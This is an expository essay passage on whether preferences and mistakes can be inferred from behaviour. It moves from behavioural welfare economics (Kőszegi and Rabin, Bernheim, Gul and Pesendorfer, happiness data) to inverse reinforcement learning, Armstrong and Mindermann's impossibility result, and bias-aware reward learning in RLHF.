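The coin example also largely escapes the charge of circularity. The observer compares the bettor's belief with the real odds, which he knows independently of her preferences. He must assume that she values money equally whichever way the coin lands, but he doesn't derive this from choices he has already classified as correct. Bernheim himself cites the example as a good case of recovering beliefs and preferences together. In one version, Kőszegi and Rabin compare Giles, who always treats heads and tails as equally likely, with Fiona, who puts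 the chance of tails at 55% after six heads. Both value a payout at its square root, and the observer can establish this for Fiona as firmly as for Giles.

Kőszegi and Rabin's method can also recover information that an analyst would lose by excluding mistaken choices. In the fruit example, only the bets after a streak reveal the bettor's taste for oranges. Bernheim and Rangel, citing Kőszegi and Rabin, accept that one can sometimes reinterpret a mistaken choice this way, but they suspect that in most cases nobody understands the person's thinking well enough to do so.

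The childbirth case is harder to settle, because there are no known odds to compare with the woman's view of the pain. Her plan may have been an indirect judgment, based on a wrong idea of what labour is like, or a direct judgment that giving birth without the drug was worth the pain. What she says afterwards could help. Bernheim would learn little if Norma said she would have been happier with apples, since this might only be regret, but he would learn a lot if she said she had forgotten about the pears. Similarly, a mother who says she had no idea how much labour would hurt gives better evidence of a mistake than one who says she wishes she had held out.

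### Leaving psychology out

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whose model of temptation came up earlier, want to keep this kind of psychology out of welfare economics. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which appeared in the same 2008 volume as Kőszegi and Rabin's chapter, they argue that economic models are about choices and make no claims about the mind or brain, so psychological evidence cannot refute them. In their view, an economist who says that a policy improves someone's welfare means only that the person would choose it. Bernheim calls them uncompromising on whether well-being can be observed. He adds that they allow other evidence to "motivate" a model, which he finds hard to distinguish from using it to test one model against another.

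Kőszegi and Rabin respond to a related view, which they attribute to no one, that economists study welfare only to find out which institutions people would agree to. They concede that preferences hidden by mistakes may be useless for that purpose, since nobody will act on them. But they think some planners also want institutions that serve people's values when people's own choices do not, and that economists can help these planners.

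Kőszegi and Rabin deny that their approach imposes the economist's own values, because they infer a person's values from her behaviour. In most of their examples, her behaviour could show any of her options to be the best one for her. They admit that their ancillary assumptions may contain value judgments, but say that the same is true of the standard approach. They are harsher about economists who ignore mistakes because mistakes are hard to observe. Ignoring mistakes means assuming that they do not exist, which is itself a strong assumption that choices cannot confirm.

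None of this refutes Gul and Pesendorfer, who can define welfare as they like. But if welfare means only what a person would choose, saying that a policy raises her welfare does not by itself give a reason to think it does her any good. The definition also needs another rule for the pregnant woman, who would choose one thing before labour and another during it.

### Measuring well-being directly

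Kőszegi and Rabin think that economists don't always need to identify mistakes. Suppose a person always picks x from {x, y}, but a reliable measure shows that she is happier when y is her only option. Then {y} is the better situation for her. She may be making a mistake when she picks x, or she may dislike turning x down, but Kőszegi and Rabin argue that a policymaker choosing only between the two situations doesn't need to know which.

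To judge a smoking ban using happiness data, Kőszegi and Rabin would compare the average happiness of everyone who is free to smoke, whether they do or not, with that of a similar population that is not free to smoke. Comparing smokers with non-smokers would be wrong, because people who choose differently from the same options probably have different preferences.

Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 study by Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan that did something similar with tobacco taxes. Gruber and Mullainathan used statistical methods to identify people likely to smoke, and found that these people were happier where tobacco taxes were higher. This comparison between high and low taxes does not depend on the natural explanation, which is that many smokers are making a mistake and the tax helps them to stop.

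Bernheim replies that the finding "proves nothing about smokers' well-being". People's answers to happiness surveys also depend on how they use the scale. If everyone treats the midpoint as normal for them, average reported happiness will stay the same however much life improves. He later notes that people with a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else but are often willing to pay large sums to have it reversed. He also shows that, under certain assumptions about how people use the scale, an event could make them worse off and still raise their reported happiness.

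Bernheim is right that the tobacco study is not proof, but by that standard choices don't prove anything about well-being either, as the impossibility theorem shows. In both cases we have to ask which assumptions are plausible. The tobacco result can be explained away only if likely smokers use the scale differently where taxes are higher, and Bernheim gives no evidence that they do. Kőszegi and Rabin are sceptical of current happiness measures, and claim only that they may be good enough to improve on the intuitions economists already rely on. Bernheim also sees a use for these measures, but in predicting what people would choose if they understood their options.

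Direct measurement does not remove the conflict between earlier and later points of view. Researchers could compare women who can have an anaesthetic on request with women who cannot, but the answer might depend on whether they asked during labour or a year later. Kőszegi and Rabin face a similar problem with a study by Philip Oreopoulos of English teenagers. A change in the law had kept these teenagers in school for an extra year. Many years later they were better off and reported being happier, but nobody had measured how unhappy the extra year had made them at the time.

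### Letting people correct their own choices

Another approach is to ask people to reconsider. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave students two choices to make together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. Kőszegi and Rabin say nobody would choose the worse combination if the two were set out like this.

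Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this idea more generally in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them a financial incentive to answer carefully. The participants then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule she had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let her change her choices or drop the rule. Many participants changed their choices to fit the rule. This is better evidence of a mistake than an economist's opinion that the rule is a good one, because the participants had endorsed the rule themselves and kept it after seeing the conflict.

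In 2025 Mullainathan, Jens Ludwig, Sophia Pink and Ashesh Rambachan proposed using algorithms to help people reach considered choices. Like the lottery experiment, this approach assumes that a person's welfare should be judged by the choice she makes after reflection. An algorithm adds a further difficulty, since the way it presents a decision may influence what she chooses.

The assumption seems reasonable for lotteries, where a participant knows the prizes and odds and can see the conflict on the page. It is much less clear that a pregnant woman should trust her considered choice over the one she makes in labour. She can reflect calmly for months before the birth, but if she has projection bias, she still won't know how much it will hurt.

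## The same problem for machines that learn human values

Some computer scientists want machines to learn what people value by watching what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a numerical statement of what an agent wants, and the machine learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, relate this method to revealed preference, though it covers long sequences of decisions as well as single choices. The method could help a robot learn a task whose goal is hard to write down. Steinhardt and Evans describe a more ambitious proposal, associated mainly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for very powerful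 AI systems to learn human values this way.

Most methods for learning human values from behavior assume that people act optimally apart from random slips. Since people also make systematic mistakes, a machine would have to infer those mistakes along with people's rewards, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's joint identification of mistakes and preferences.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask whether a machine could infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone. In their model, a person moves between states and takes an action in each. Her reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. Her behaviour, called her policy π, specifies what she does in each state. The planner p is the rule, including any biases, that turns a reward function into behaviour, so p(R)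 = π. A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair if together they produce exactly the observed behaviour.

The machine is given a person's complete behaviour π, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer cannot help. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

To prove it, let the planner p ignore the reward function and always produce π. Then p(R) = π for every R. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may love coffee, hate it or not care, because each of these preferences can be paired with a planner that makes her drink it.

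The paper also gives a bound on how badly a machine could serve her as a result. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for her true reward function. Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown that for any policy the machine might follow, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. The machine cannot rule out that reward function by observing her behaviour.

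### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores what a person wants is a strange explanation of her behaviour, so it is natural to look for the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then describe three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate.

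- She wants nothing. Her reward is always zero, and an indifferent planner produces π regardless.
- She wants only to do whatever she does. Her reward is 1 for the action that π specifies and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates doing whatever she does, and always does what she hates most. Her reward is −1 for the action that π specifies and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

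All three degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be. The shortest program for any compatible pair becomes a program for π with a short extra instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 500, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,500 bits.

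Simplicity also does not show whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. Reversing both signs takes only a short instruction, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation of human behaviour is written as the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the few operations used above are short. Given that assumption, they prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and that reversing the signs makes little difference to complexity.

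They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair, the one that fits our ordinary judgments about what people want and where they go wrong, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their argument is informal. The sensible pair has to contain the details of every human bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the sensible pair would have to specify how much more. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and one person's judgments can change. Nobody has yet found a simple way to get from behaviour to a sensible account of preferences and mistakes.

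If the conjecture is true, a machine that looks for the simplest explanation will favour a degenerate one. If it is false, simplicity still gives little reason to prefer the sensible pair to the same pair with both signs reversed. So the part they prove is enough to show that simplicity cannot determine what people want.

### The coin bettor in reverse

Kőszegi and Rabin's coin bettor illustrates the reversal. After three heads, she values ($85, $120) at $106 and ($120, $90) at $102, so she takes the first. A hypothetical second woman has the same beliefs, but she dislikes each dollar as much as the bettor likes it and always picks what she likes least. She values the two bets at −106 and −102, so she also takes ($85, $120). She takes the same fruit bets as the bettor too, and would choose an orange over an apple because she dislikes oranges more.

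The two women would always make the same choices, but what is good for one is bad for the other. The ordinary bettor is better off betting on the fresh coin, where her choice pays more on average. The reversed bettor is better off betting on the coin that has just landed heads three times, and would be happier still if she received no money.

Kőszegi and Rabin exclude her by assuming that people prefer more money to less, but their conclusion about the fruit needs a further assumption. Another person could like money and know that the coin is fair, but deliberately take the worse bet after a streak. After three heads, she chooses a bet that pays $102.50 on average over one that pays $105, and four pieces of fruit over five. With a fresh coin, she takes the better bets. Her choices match all those in the 2007 paper, whether she prefers oranges or apples.

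Kőszegi and Rabin write that only a false belief or unusual preferences about money can explain bets that don't match the true odds. This woman has neither, but they can exclude her case because they assume earlier in the chapter that what people do is closely tied to what they are trying to achieve. Few people would dispute that assumption, but we can't confirm it from her choices.

Reversed preferences are not always so far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. She calls his bet. She may want his money and be judging by the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he will. We could tell which by looking at how she reached the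 decision, but only if we knew what the parts of her reasoning stood for. Working that out for a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

### Comparing the two impossibility results

Armstrong and Mindermann do not cite Kőszegi and Rabin. They cite Samuelson on revealed preference, and they consider his assumption of rational choice to be often an acceptable approximation. Even so, the two arguments have a lot in common.

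Kőszegi and Rabin's ancillary assumptions are what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation cannot supply. All four think we should make such assumptions openly instead of giving up on inferring preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some normative assumptions. Kőszegi and Rabin rely on the same kind of agreement when they appeal to common sense about painful death.

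The constructions are also similar. A rational bettor who likes betting against streaks, and so appears to commit the gambler's fallacy, closely resembles the greedy planner that is rewarded for doing whatever the person did. The proof of Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem can even start with that reward function. Kőszegi and Rabin call their theorem trivial once stated, and Armstrong and Mindermann label their own argument "Trivial proof".

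But the two theorems rest on different assumptions. Kőszegi and Rabin assume the person is rational and let her well-being depend on her choice set, so her choices still show which option is best for her within each set. Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary, so her choices do not show even that. Solving Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would not solve Kőszegi and Rabin's, because a machine that knew a person was rational still could not tell which choice sets were better for her.

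Machine learning has a closer counterpart to the economists' theorem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even an expert who behaves optimally does not reveal her reward function. We can assign each state an arbitrary number, then change her reward for each action by subtracting the current state's number and adding the next state's number, discounted as future rewards are. Over a long sequence, all these numbers cancel except the starting state's, so her best course of action stays the same. The ambiguity is harmless if the machine only has to choose actions from a fixed starting point, but it matters a great deal to a welfare economist because a policy such as a smoking ban changes where people start.

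Economists who study sequences of choices face the same limits. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour reveals only the differences in value between actions in the same state, and researchers need further assumptions to learn more. A strong one is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. An observer who assumed this about the coin bettor could never discover that she misjudges the coin.

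The results also bear on how Kőszegi and Rabin choose between theories. They favour the gambler's fallacy over a taste for betting against streaks partly because it is simpler and partly because it applies to other kinds of behaviour. Both are good reasons to reject that taste as an explanation, but neither counts against the reversed bettor, who is about as simple to describe as the ordinary bettor and behaves identically in every setting.

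### Would the argument defeat physics too?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much, because it would apply to physics too. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behavior by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics also allows degenerate explanations. The universe could have started empty, with laws that list everything that will happen, or the initial conditions could contain the whole history, with laws that do nothing. Both explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, yet most of us think that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, works in physics.

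Kokotajlo also challenges the conjecture, arguing that the sensible pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate human behaviour. The shortest program for a degenerate pair would then have to contain the sensible pair to produce π, so it would be slightly longer. He doubts that simplicity is sufficient, but says that Armstrong and Mindermann have not ruled it out.

Armstrong replies that physicists are trying to predict what happens, including what would happen under other conditions. The equivalent for human behaviour is finding π. He agrees that simplicity can help with that, but says that dividing π into preferences and mistakes is a separate step. Unlimited data and computing power would solve the physicist's problem, but a machine that knew π perfectly would still have to choose a division. He adds that the sensible pair must be more complex than π, because it determines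 where people are biased and by how much, as well as what they do. The exception would be if there were a simple way to work out the biases from π, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo answers that a physicist who knew every event in history would still want the laws, to work out what would have happened under other conditions.

Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture is unproven, and that the sensible pair can be complex and still be the simplest. His comparison with physics is a weaker reply to the reversal of signs. Two minus signs that cancel out in the laws of physics change no prediction, and nothing else depends on them. But if a machine is supposed to help someone, whether it gives her money or takes it away depends on the signs. Neither version is obviously simpler, either, since "pick the highest" is about as long as "pick the lowest".

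### Wrong models and learned ones

In practice, researchers choose a model of how people behave and hope that it is accurate enough. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from random slips assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, whereas a model that allows for a bias towards the present never gives that conclusion such a high probability.

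Skalse and Abate ask more generally how wrong a model of people's choices can be before it leads to the wrong reward function. They count an inferred reward function as close enough if it has the same best policies as the true one or, on a stricter test, ranks all policies the same way. The assumption that people act optimally is highly sensitive to error. The Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, can tolerate at least moderate errors. None of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount factor, which measures how much less people care about later rewards, or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. An observer who assumes that the coin bettor knows the true odds makes this last kind of mistake.

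Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to avoid choosing a model by learning the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. With that assumption alone, the network could still represent an agent as minimising the reverse of its true reward, so they also assumed either that the agent was close to optimal or that its reward was already known in some of the tasks.

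The option with known rewards closely resembles Kőszegi and Rabin's use of money bets to interpret fruit bets. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so imprecisely that the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit of learning.

Recent work makes more specific assumptions about how people err. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, and an AI system that sees her choices but not the results. Suppose she mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time then looks to her as if it succeeds 70% of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. The system can only guess which of the two users she is. Kőszegi and Rabin's observer can do better because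 he knows the true odds of the coin.

The user may instead have confirmation bias, discounting failures more the surer she is of an option. Biechy and colleagues prove that the system can detect this by making an option she is already confident about fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will probably stick with it. The proof assumes that the system knows what form the bias would take, that the user otherwise learns from experience in a particular rational way, and that she wants to succeed. Someone who wanted to fail might also stay with the failing option.

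People may also choose badly because they are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that how much a machine can infer about their preferences depends on what it assumes about their learning. If it assumes only that their average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero, it can infer which action they prefer in each state. To estimate their reward function with a known margin of error, it needs a stronger assumption, similar to the Boltzmann model.

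*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who overlook things when they show a robot what to do. The robot draws their attention to features they may have neglected and asks for new demonstrations, which it treats as more reliable on those features. This assumes that directing people's attention improves their demonstrations without changing what they want. Kőszegi and Rabin similarly need to specify circumstances in which people do not make mistakes.

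Training language models raises the problem on a large scale. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, and infer a reward function from their replies using the Boltzmann model. The model's rationality parameter represents how reliably people pick the answer with the higher reward, and developers usually keep it fixed. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead vary it from one comparison to the next, using a language model to judge where cognitive bias is likely. They report that this produces a more rational model even when the human preferences are strongly biased. The method relies on the language model's judgments about what counts as a bias, which are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

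The Boltzmann model contains another such assumption. Its predictions depend on the rationality parameter multiplied by the difference in reward between the two answers, so reversing the signs of both leaves every prediction unchanged. Developers avoid concluding that people prefer the worse answers only because they assume the parameter is positive.
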